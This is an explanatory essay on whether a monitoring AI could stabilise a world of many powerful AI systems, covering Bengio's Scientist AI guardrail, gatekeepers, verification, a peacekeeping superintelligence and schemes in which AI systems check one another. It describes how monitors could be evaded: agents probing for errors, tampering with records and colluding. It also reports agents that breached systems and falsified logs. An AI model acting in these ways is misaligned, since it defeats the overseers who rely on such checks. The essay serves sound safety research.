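# Could a specialised monitoring AI stabilise a world of many powerful AI systems, and what would that require?

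## What is the claim, and what would the monitor have to stabilise?

A monitoring AI, or monitor, is an AI system that checks other AI systems and reports, blocks or punishes violations of agreed rules. Some researchers think that in a world where rival companies and states all run powerful AI, a system that only checks the others might help prevent catastrophe or war. Designs range from a filter on one company's software to a machine with more power than any government.

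The setting is a multi-actor world, where several companies or states control powerful AI systems and none can dictate to the rest. Most writers call it multipolar. This fits the present well enough. A post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI risk, puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another on the main capability trends of the last couple of years. Among states, the United States leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to former US official Chris McGuire in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

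This closeness may not last. Much of the debate is about a future superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Planned Obsolescence argues that if AI systems speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could become a vast gap in capability. Everyone else might then have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI.

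### Four sources of instability

Racing is the most familiar danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that commercial and military competition rewards developers for building more autonomous systems with less caution, even if everyone loses in the end. (Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a Turing Award-winning computer scientist.)

How much a monitor could do about a race depends on what the racers want. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race or pause. In one case, a "trust game", each state would pause if it knew the other was pausing, but neither wants to pause alone. Suppose, with invented scores, that a state values a joint pause at 4, racing alone at 3, a joint race at 2 and pausing alone at 1. If it thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing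 is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. Good evidence that the rival will pause can therefore be enough to end this kind of race.

If we swap the top two scores, so that racing alone is worth 4 and a joint pause 3, racing is the better choice at every value of *p*. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a single round of it between the United States and China. In that game, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. A monitor that only informs the two sides does not help them here. Either someone has to penalise racing, or the two sides must play enough rounds for each to make its restraint depend on the other's.

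Fear that a rival will gain decisive superiority could start a war before anyone has built a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues by the same logic that adversaries would probably threaten or attack a state project to build superintelligence. A non-nuclear attack might be the more tempting option, since the attacker could hope to escape full retaliation.

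There are reasons to doubt this. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, and an attack on the other side's data centres would risk nuclear war. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat a first strike even if a superintelligence helped with it, and others who expect espionage to erode any lead. But it adds that groundless fears could still make states quick to use force in a crisis. If so, a monitor would have to convince the frightened side, as well as be right about what its rival is doing.

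Misuse by small groups is a separate problem, because a treaty or a balance of forces between great powers does little to restrain a terrorist cell. Bengio wrote in *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* that frontier systems already ease access to expertise that only virologists, nuclear scientists and elite programmers once had. As capable AI spreads, the monitor would have to watch more people.

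Finally, AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, may act outside their instructions. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent may come to pursue its own preservation without being asked to, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. The actual incidents of 2026 were more limited. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A cross-border intrusion of this kind could also feed the fear of attack, since the victim may not know at first whether a government ordered it. The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, and one expert told VOA that unauthorised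 access by an agent would be a likely reason to use it.

### What would count as stable

Arms control offers a starting point for defining stability. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), strategic stability in its narrowest sense means that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability). *The Manhattan Trap* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union pursued crisis stability in a joint statement that gave priority to weapons able to survive an attack. A state has little to gain from a first strike that cannot disarm its victim.

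For AI this sense is too narrow, because it leaves out terrorists and runaway agents. A multi-actor world is stable, in the sense needed for judging monitors, if it meets three conditions:

- No actor gains by striking first, whether with missiles, sabotage or a sudden secret project.
- No single misuse or runaway system causes harm from which the world cannot recover.
- No one, be it a company, a state or an AI, takes permanent control.

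In a world like that, companies can still fail, the lead can change hands, and accidents can happen, some of them serious. The conditions can also conflict, because an authority strong enough to stop every attack and misuse might be strong enough to make itself permanent.

The third condition is meant to guard against a singleton, at least a permanent one. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine.

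The case for a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers may never solve, including dangerous arms races. The risk is that everyone would depend on a single power. When one state among many goes wrong, its rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and other countries remain as models for reform. Bostrom notes that a bad singleton would lack these correctives, and that surveillance and other security technologies might make it perpetually stable. A multi-actor order keeps the correctives but has to prevent arms races some other way. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that the prospect of one power taking over could provoke its rivals to attack first. Aiming for a singleton could therefore cause the war it was supposed to prevent.

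### Three forms of the claim

The most modest proposal gives each AI agent a guardrail, a monitor that can veto the agent's actions before it carries them out. Bengio and colleagues would use a "Scientist AI" as the monitor, a system designed to estimate the probability of harm without having goals of its own. Guardrails bear most directly on runaway agents, and on misuse to the extent that the people misusing an AI have to use a guarded one. Guardrails do much less about racing or the fear of a rival. Bengio and colleagues write that technical solutions alone cannot deal with the risks, and they also call for regulation and international treaties. They hope coordination will become easier once safer systems can supply many of the benefits that companies and states are racing for.

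A second group of researchers starts from the rivals and considers verification, the means by which one party gains evidence that another is keeping an agreement. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal scheme would do this while protecting both parties' most important secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether states can agree on anything may depend on verification. Harack makes the claim about peace most explicitly in a later article, *AI Verification* (2026). He writes that peace remains possible as long as it looks preferable to war, and that keeping it so requires credible information, for instance that a rival is not turning civilian AI to military use or building a superintelligence. His scheme would run agreed checks on private data and reveal only the results. Verification of this kind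 raises *p* in the trust game above.

Ordinary programs could do many of these checks. An AI would presumably be needed where the rule requires judgement, such as deciding whether a model contains too much knowledge about biological weapons.

Chinese researchers now work on this subject alongside Western ones. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how the two countries might verify shared safety commitments. They have made few such commitments so far. That same month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

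The most ambitious version is a superintelligence that keeps the peace. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that a leading power, or preferably a coalition that includes both the United States and China, build an AI to prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the rise of competing superintelligences that might defeat it. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a minimal government protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The AI would act on all four sources of instability at once. The proposal depends on two things that nobody has yet achieved: a reliable way to make a superintelligence do what its builders intend, and an agreement among the major powers on what that should be.

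The night watchman may be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. It would have the first power in his definition, because its duties include protecting its own position. Whether it would have the second is less clear, because states would still tax and govern their own people. But Bostrom says a singleton could be a superintelligence that works almost unnoticed and only guarantees certain background conditions, such as security. On that reading, the night watchman would preserve a world of many actors by placing one agency above them, which is an odd way to defend a multi-actor order.

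### Narrow in capability or narrow in remit

A monitor can be specialised in its capability or in its remit. A monitor with narrow capability is good at inspection and useless for anything else. A monitor with a narrow remit is authorised to check and act on only certain things, but may be able to do much more, just as a customs officer who only inspects luggage may have a doctorate in chemistry.

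Bengio and colleagues see a place for AI with narrow capability, such as systems that know only one field of science. But they require their guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, because a cleverer agent could find a way around it. They instead restrict the guardrail's power to act and its capacity to have goals.

Harack's checking code comes closest to the limited machine. Its designers can make it unable to remember or transmit anything the job does not require, and all parties can inspect every byte of it. Nobody can currently read a large neural network in that way, so the assurance would weaken if an AI took over the judging.

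The night watchman has a narrow remit, but it has to be more capable than every other AI. The night-watchman proposal would have it keep improving itself so that other systems can advance safely without overtaking it. The remit is still broader than "keeping the peace", since it also covers premature claims to outer space and extortion in negotiations between states.

So the proposals pursue safety in different ways. A monitor with narrow capabilities is easier to trust but probably also easier to outwit. If only its remit is narrow, it may keep up with the systems it checks, but people have to rely on it to stay within limits it could overstep.

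### The four steps

Every version requires four steps. The monitor must observe what is going on, judge whether it breaks the rules, and warn someone or block the action. Finally, the offender must be unable to ignore the response, switch the monitor off or try again elsewhere. For example, in an imagined Russian attack on Poland, the night watchman sees the preparations, recognises an invasion, warns Russia that the attack will fail and, if Russia goes ahead anyway, destroys the weapons without injuring anyone.

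| Step | Guardrail | Verification tool | Peacekeeping superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | An agent's proposed actions | Records of an actor's computing | Armies, biological threats and AI training |
| Judge | How likely is harm? | Did the computing follow the agreed rules? | Does this break the peace? |
| Warn or block | Veto the action | Report the result to the other party | Warn the offender |
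| Make it stick | Left to the operator and the law | Left to the parties to the agreement | Use force |

Only the peacekeeper has an answer of its own in the last row. The others depend on people and governments to act.

A chain of this kind is less reliable than its individual steps. If each of the four steps works 95% of the time, and they succeed or fail independently, all four succeed in about 81% of cases (0.95⁴), so nearly one violation in five gets through. Independence is a simplification, but without it the overall figure would still lie between 80%, if no two steps ever failed on the same case, and 95%, if they always failed together. The assumption that every step works 95% of the time is shakier, because a violator will look for the weakest step.

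The first step may be weak. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices fitted to AI hardware that would make it possible to prove what a data centre has and has not been used for. These devices provide no information about data centres that lack them, where governments could continue to race in secret.

The main American agreement of 2026 falls short at the last step. In September Trump and the leaders of six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investment compares the accord with that committee's agreements with private firms, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Nothing in the accord legally compels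 the signatories to change their behaviour. They "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, and the word "will" appears only at the end, where they commit to meeting regularly.

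## How would a monitoring AI judge another system's actions?

The Scientist AI is the most fully worked-out design for a guardrail, but it is still mostly theoretical. The same is true of the gatekeeper, a stricter kind of monitor that allows an action only with a checkable proof or bound.

### A predictor without goals

Language models first learn by imitating human text, and developers then reward them for answers that people like. LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio directs the research, argues in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that this training can give a model unintended goals, because the model may pick up human drives from the text or learn to flatter and deceive for approval. A monitor with such goals might approve actions that served them.

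The Scientist AI could predict what a liar will do, as a detective can, but its training would not reward it for anything that happens after it answers.

The approach proposed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts with training data that records direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a claim somebody made, with its source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The training data would record that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim itself is false.

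If the predictor were trained on records alone, it would learn what people tend to say, which is close to what language models already learn. So for every record that someone claimed X, the predictor must also estimate the probability that X is true, as one possible cause of the claim. Other possible causes are that the author was lying or had something to sell. Bengio and colleagues expect the truth of X to explain much of why people claim it, because a single fact can account for reports by many authors in many languages. They treat this as an assumption to be tested by experiment.

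The predictor then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the weights that a perfect reasoner would give to rival theories of the world after seeing the data. Each theory starts with a prior weight, larger for theories with a short description, and gains or loses weight according to how well it fits the data. The probability of a statement is the weighted average of the theories' predictions. There are far too many theories to calculate this average exactly, so a neural network learns to estimate it. On hard questions, a second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor assigns a probability to each, and people can read them afterwards.

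Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the form of the model. An honest predictor can still be wrong, but it doesn't adjust an answer because of the effects that giving it will have.

Ordinary software connects the predictor to the agent it checks. When the agent proposes an action, the software queries the predictor for the probability that the action would cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. This software does have a goal, avoiding harm, but people write the goal into code they can inspect.

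### The veto rule

In its plain form, the rule is to block an action if

*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … > *T*

where *w* is the weight of each theory, *h* is the probability of harm if that theory is true, and *T* is the highest risk the operator will accept.

Suppose an AI agent wants to install a software package on a company's servers, and the monitor has three theories about the package.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
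|---|---|---|---|
| It is a routine update | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| It contains a serious bug | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| It gives the agent a back door | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.0180 |

The average is 0.0229. With a threshold of 0.03, the installation goes ahead, although nearly four fifths of the estimated risk comes from the back door.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious rule, which uses the worst estimate among the plausible theories. One theory is assumed to be right, but the monitor doesn't know which, so averaging the estimates can understate the risk if the correct theory has little weight. Using the worst estimate from any theory avoids this, but then a single implausible theory could block every action. If a theory needs at least 5% of the weight to be plausible, the worst estimate in the example is 0.05, and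 the monitor blocks the installation.

The cautious rule blocks the package because of the possible bug. The back door falls below the 5% cut-off, so it doesn't affect the estimate. With a threshold of 0.06, the rule would let the package through. Lowering the cut-off from 5% to 1% would raise the estimate to 0.9, and the monitor would then block the package at almost any threshold, so the choice of cut-off can matter more than the choice of threshold.

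The mathematics gives some guidance on where to set the cut-off. In the exact version, a theory is plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. In the example, α = 0.05 gives the same result as the simple 5% cut-off. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the worst plausible estimate never falls below the true probability of harm. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so if the true theory had a prior weight of 0.1, α would have to be below 0.005. The back-door theory would then count as plausible.

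A correct theory of anything as complicated as the real world would presumably start with a far smaller weight than 0.1. The cut-off would have to shrink with it, which would give increasingly far-fetched theories a veto. The proof also assumes that the true theory is on the list.

The same paper tests the rule in a small game. A player chooses among ten slot machines and learns from each payoff which of the others are likely to pay well. If a payoff exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so profit and safety conflict. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns with several guardrails. When α was close to 0, the cautious guardrail blocked nearly everything, so the player survived but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the player often died. At values in between, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes with lower earnings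 and more deaths.

This is a modest result for the cautious rule. The game has 1,024 possible hidden states, all equally likely at the start, so the guarantee covers only values of α below about 0.001. At higher values of α, the estimates still exceeded the true risk more often than the theory guaranteed, but mainly for the safer actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

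A low threshold for each action may also permit a high overall risk. At a threshold of 0.1, the player often died even when the guardrail had access to the true probabilities. If a player takes 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk of death, the chance of dying is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

In the 2026 version, the monitor instead compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. It blocks the release if the log-odds of harm, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*, would rise by more than a set threshold. This rule allows larger increases in probability when harm is already fairly likely than when it is unlikely. Going from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70 to the log-odds, while going from 40% to 50% adds only about 0.41. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore block the first change and allow the second, even though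 the second adds ten times as many percentage points of risk.

It also assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice. This is usually true for a chatbot, but a monitor that delays an emergency patch during a cyberattack may do harm. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis and a cautious fallback action.

### The safety case of July 2026

The guardrail depends on the predictor, so a predictor that hid dangers would disable its own guardrail. The 2026 paper tries to bound the probability that training produces such a predictor. It counts a predictor as dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an overall limit.

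Bengio and colleagues first sort all possible predictors by loss, a score for how far a predictor's answers are from the Bayesian ideal. Predictors in the same narrow band of loss are about equally accurate, and some share of them may be dangerous. *R* is the largest dangerous share in any band before training, when the predictors are random. *C* is the most by which training can multiply the share in any band. The theorem says that at every step of training

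probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

For instance, if at most one random predictor in a million is dangerous at any level of loss, and training multiplies that share by at most 100, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in 10,000.

The proof takes a few lines. The bound holds within each band, so it also holds for the average over all of them. The paper calls the theorem algebraic if *C* exists. The bound is reassuring only if *C* and *R* are small, which the paper argues but does not prove.

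Their argument about *R* is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental health chatbot severely harms 100 users over 100 critical exchanges with each, so the guardrail would have to miss 10,000 dangerous replies. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, which is a decimal point followed by 19,999 zeros and a 1.

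Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But if errors are not independent, the figure can be very different. A predictor that had wrongly learned that people who joke about suicide are never at risk might make thousands of mistakes for that one reason. Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic error that happened to enable serious harm would be rare among predictors of similar accuracy, and that nothing in training would favour it. This argument is persuasive for elaborate plots, but less so for ordinary blind spots, which can enable harm without any plotting.

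The argument about *C* depends on consequence invariance, which means that training must not favour a predictor because of what its answers bring about. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one in which a coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails. If we swapped the labels, the training process should treat the predictors exactly as before. A process that rewarded predictors for causing heads would fail this test. The paper proves that the ideal Bayesian posterior passes it, but acknowledges that it is hard to certify from outside whether a real training process does.

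The whole system is safe only if several other conditions also hold. The data and the prior must not have been rigged, training must include enough questions about harm, and the guardrail must be one that would keep the total risk within the limit if the predictor were perfect. Checking each answer separately does not guarantee the last condition. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that adds 0.05 or more to the log-odds of a disaster, and the system gives 1,000 answers that each add 0.01. If the effects add up, a one-in-a-million risk rises to about 2% without the guardrail blocking any answer. The paper suggests a risk budget for the whole run but leaves the details to future work.

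A weaker result doesn't depend on *C* being small. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the Bayesian ideal and so become as safe as a perfect predictor behind the same guardrail. But this only describes the end of the process, and a system could be dangerous before then.

The paper reports no experiments. It proposes training predictors from many random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would show that *R* is not small, but finding none would prove little, since neither *R* nor *C* can be computed directly. I expect *R* to be especially hard to measure at low loss, where it matters most, because random networks almost never have a loss as low as a trained network's.

 

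The argument is also narrower than the title suggests. LawZero notes that it does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. The 2026 paper also leaves open whether its guarantees hold when several such predictors interact, as they would in a multi-actor world. One-off mistakes matter a great deal for stability, because a monitor with no hidden goals could still let through a catastrophe if it once failed to recognise the design of a pandemic pathogen.

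### The gatekeeper

Under the veto rule, an action goes ahead unless the monitor finds too much risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) reverses this default with a gatekeeper that blocks any action lacking a quantitative guarantee of safety.

The design has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's surroundings respond to what it does, a safety specification states a property the system must have, and a verifier checks whether the system has that property in the modelled world. For an AI that controls part of an electricity grid, the world model would cover the power lines, the generators and the range of possible demand. The specification might require that no line ever carries more than its rated load. The verifier would then look for a proof that the AI's control plan meets this requirement at every level of demand in the range, or at least for a bound on the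 probability of failure.

The world model should include every future effect that bears on the specification, and where the details are uncertain, it should err on the side of including more possible outcomes. It can leave out everything else, which for the grid could mean most of chemistry and all of politics. Such a model is feasible for a power line, but the relevant effects of an AI that negotiates contracts or writes software for strangers depend on human behaviour, which nobody can model nearly as precisely.

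A great advantage of a gatekeeper, if it works, is that nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI, but a short and simple program can check it. People would still have to trust the world model and the specification, since a correct proof guarantees nothing if the model is wrong.

The two designs overlap. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues adopted the three parts, using the weighted theories as the world model and the veto rule as the verifier. They also wrote that it was an open question whether and how the wider programme could succeed.

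Work from 2026 suggests that the question is still open. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for the next generation of agents, which it argues should learn world models that a verifier can analyse formally. It points to early results in which researchers could measure the error in a learned model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe. Errors can enter through the observations, the model's memory, the planning or the execution, and can persist when the model updates. A gatekeeper that inherited such errors could issue a valid certificate for a dangerous plan.

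### Could a pure predictor become an agent?

A system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on its answers. If its developers rewarded it for accuracy over the long run, it could earn more reward by making the world more predictable. Some forecasts also fulfil themselves. A trusted forecast of a bank run may start one, while a trusted forecast of calm may prevent one. If either forecast would come true once announced, the predictor could decide whether the run happens by choosing which to announce.

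Most of the design's details are meant to prevent this. The training data stay fixed, so no answer can improve the predictor's score by changing the world. The predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes long plans harder. When several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, the outer software chooses between them by a written rule, such as taking the safer one. Bengio and colleagues (2025) add that users can ask about a hypothetical world in which nobody ever sees the answer.

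They also argue that theories with hidden agendas would get less weight than simpler ones, because each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior weight. Ten bits of secret instructions would cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. This is a good reason to expect honest theories to outweigh deceptive ones in an ideal Bayesian calculation, but a neural network only approximates that calculation, and its internal workings could contain a goal-directed process that no stated theory describes.

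Alignment researchers call a closely related problem eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents when it may have learned to say something else. The Explainer helps somewhat, because its statements have to improve the predictions and fit together, so a smooth but empty justification would raise the loss. The 2026 paper concedes that knowledge the network cannot put into words may stay hidden. Its final answer is that a hidden process could do serious harm only through many coordinated errors, so the defence against hidden goals is about as strong as the case that *C* and *R* are small.

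The predictor could also go wrong if its developers compared versions in use and kept the one that performed best. Companies normally develop products this way, but the 2026 rules forbid it for the predictor because it would select versions for their consequences. If a monitor missed an attack, its developers could only add a record of the attack to the data for the next training run. They could not keep whichever version led to the fewest incidents. A company under commercial pressure, or a government in a crisis, might find this hard to accept, and outsiders might not notice if it broke the rules.

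Anyone with access can also turn the predictor into an agent on purpose. They only need to ask it which action would best achieve some goal, carry out that action, feed back the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2025 paper and call for security measures and laws to prevent it. A rival state with a copy of a very good monitor would already have most of what it needs for a very capable agent.

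### Can anyone write down what harm is?

The monitor needs a definition of harm, and definitions have loopholes. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to drafting laws, because people with something to gain will look for ways to follow a law's wording while defeating its purpose. The 2026 paper lets the designers choose the harmful event, and says that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

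The Scientist AI partly addresses the problem of ambiguous rules. Its designers can describe a harm in ordinary language, and the predictor can assign probabilities to several readings of the description. Suppose the rule forbids "serious damage to critical infrastructure", and it is unclear whether a hospital's booking system counts. If one plausible reading includes the system, the predictor gives an attack on it a higher probability of harm, and the guardrail is more likely to block the attack. A rigid definition that left out booking systems would not cover this case.

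Bengio and colleagues also say that the definition need not be perfect, because training does not push the predictor to exploit it. That is a fair point about the predictor, but an agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes is searching for errors in the monitor, even if nobody intended it to. The 2024 paper lists this among its open problems, and the 2026 paper puts adversarial queries outside its scope. The 2026 paper does say that the way the predictor reads text should give some protection. If a document contained a hidden instruction to ignore the rules, the predictor would receive it as a record that somebody wrote those words, not as a command. Attackers could still target the software that separates facts from reports.

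Tampering with the evidence is an even harder problem. Suppose the monitor has two theories, one in which its data show when harm occurs and another in which they show when someone *records* harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. An agent that deleted the records of its misdeeds would look harmless under the second theory. The cautious rule can help if its cut-off is low enough to keep both theories under consideration. The monitor can then block the first tampering attempt, provided that tampering counts as a harm under the first theory. If an attempt succeeded, the false records would start to favour the wrong theory.

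A gatekeeper is more vulnerable to gaps in the definition because its proof covers only what is in the specification. A grid controller proven never to overload a line could still cut off a hospital. Precise specifications are realistic for bridges, aircraft controls and some computer code, but no one has a comparable specification for "does not help anyone seize power".

### Is advanced AI unmonitorable in principle?

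Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Monitorability of AI* (2024) that no one can reliably foresee some capabilities of advanced AI. Such systems are unpredictable and hard to explain, and new abilities can emerge without warning. If he is right, a system that passes its tests before release may still have a dangerous ability.

This objection applies more strongly to testing before release than to a guardrail. A guardrail judges actions as the agent proposes them, so it can stop a cyberattack even if no one predicted that the agent would learn to hack. But it still has to work out what the action would do. If the agent is much more capable than the monitor, a harmful plan may consist of steps that all look innocent.

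There is also a mathematical proof that no checker can always determine whether running a program would cause harm, which Alfonseca and colleagues applied to superintelligence in 2016. Suppose such a checker existed. For any harmless program, we could write a new one that runs it and does something harmful as soon as it finishes. The new program causes harm only if the old one eventually stops, so the checker could determine whether any program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

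The proof is sound, but a monitor can be useful without being a perfect checker. It can block any action it cannot judge. Programmers already accept tools that reject some correct code because the tools cannot establish that it is correct. The monitor's task is also smaller than the one in the proof. According to the 2024 paper, nobody can test an AI on every possible input, but judging one action in one situation may be manageable.

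A monitor that blocks any action whose risk it cannot bound will raise false alarms. If an agent's work becomes so complex that the monitor can seldom bound the risk, the monitor will block most of what makes the agent valuable, and the agent's owner will be tempted to switch the monitor off. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as their first open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still wrongly classify harmless actions as harmful. The impossibility results therefore leave room for a safe monitor, but they do not show that it would allow enough actions for anyone to want it.

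### Would it arrive in time?

The 2026 paper specifies what the software that sorts facts from reports must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm. It is also unclear how well the predictor would perform. The paper argues that with the same data and computing power, the predictor could in principle learn everything a standard language model learns, but acknowledges that it has not tested this. A guardrail that lagged a few years behind the agents it monitors could be useless against the most dangerous ones.

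The full Scientist AI design cannot start from an existing language model, because its guarantees depend on training with sorted data from the beginning. The proposal does suggest fine-tuning an existing model as an experiment, to see whether the method improves safety and reasoning. A monitor built this way could be ready much sooner, but it might keep the human drives and desire for approval that the Scientist AI is supposed to lack.

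In 2025, Bengio and colleagues responded to the worry about timing with a strategy they call "anytime preparedness". They proposed working on quick, limited safeguards and the ambitious design in parallel, so that whenever dangerous systems arrive, the best available monitor is better than it was before. This is sensible when nobody knows how much time there is. Under this strategy, though, the first monitors in wide use will probably be ordinary models with some extra training, and the theorem of July 2026 does not apply to them.

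## Could several untrusted systems check one another instead?

If the first widely used monitors are ordinary models with some extra training, people may not be able to trust any one of them. They might still trust a group of models that check one another, much as a bank can rely on its accounts without assuming that every cashier is honest.

The engineer Eric Drexler argued for this approach in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and restated the argument in a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He considers very capable question-answering systems, any of which might lie to pursue its own goal. A lie succeeds only if the systems that check the answer let it pass. The designer can therefore make the whole arrangement trustworthy without making every system honest, as long as a conspiracy among them would fail.

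### Dividing the work

Drexler divides a large task into four kinds of work. Some AI systems compete to propose plans and criticise them. People choose a plan, with advice from systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule. Separate systems oversee the work and report to people, who can change the plan.

Suppose a government has a model design a vaccine factory. Other models would review the design, officials would decide whether to use it, and different agents would order the equipment. If the designer had hidden something dangerous in the plans, it would have no control over any of them.

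In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler stresses that these are roles and that one very capable model could fill all of them. That would save money, but the designer and its critics would then be copies of the same model.

### What makes collusion hard

Drexler lists conditions that help systems to collude, and opposite conditions that disrupt collusion.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
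| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless everyone joins |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Free between any pair | A few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, with actions hard to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared by all | Not shared |

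Repeated dealings make collusion easier because a system that stays silent about another's misconduct can receive a favour in return later. If each decision is one-off and the systems keep no memory, neither can promise the other a future favour.

The effect of a defector may matter most. Suppose ten systems review a plan, and one convincing objection is enough to stop it. If each system has an independent 30% chance of objecting, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the ten are copies that always make the same choice, that chance is 70%.

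Drexler argues that designers would have other reasons to want most of the conditions that disrupt collusion. Varied critics catch more mistakes, limited communication between systems prevents unwanted dependencies, and using a fixed model afresh on each problem gives stable results. Starting afresh suits question-answering systems better than agents that work on one project for weeks and need to remember what they have done.

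One objection is that twenty systems far cleverer than their designers would find a way to cooperate if they all benefited. They might not need to communicate, because each could predict what the others would do and stay silent if it expected them to do the same. Drexler's conditions make this harder but not impossible, since a system can probably predict its own copy much better than it can predict one with different training and goals. The more capable the systems are, the more the scheme depends on real differences between them.

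### An AI police force

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives an early account of how to reward AI systems for checking one another. It compares the scheme to the methods governments use to prevent coups. Some systems, the "watchdogs", monitor the "workers" and each other. A watchdog earns a reward if it convincingly shows that another system attempted something unacceptable, and a penalty if its accusation is invalid or unjustified.

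The watchdogs are there to raise the chance of catching misconduct. An AI that weighs up its options will behave if

*D* > (1 − *q*)*S* + *qC*

where *D* is what it gets by behaving, *S* is what it gets from successful misconduct, *C* is what it gets if caught, and *q* is the chance of being caught. In one example, developers train an AI to care only about a score between 0 and 1. It gets at least 0.9 for behaving and 0 if caught. Even if successful misconduct would earn the full 1, a chance of capture above 10% is enough to deter it.

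The result depends heavily on what the AI wants. If it valued successful misconduct at 100 on the same scale, *q* would have to exceed 99.1%. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to be confident about an AI's motives, and think strongly superhuman systems might escape the incentives entirely.

They name two weaknesses specific to the police force: it depends on people being able to verify the accusations, and on the watchdogs not colluding with the workers or with each other.

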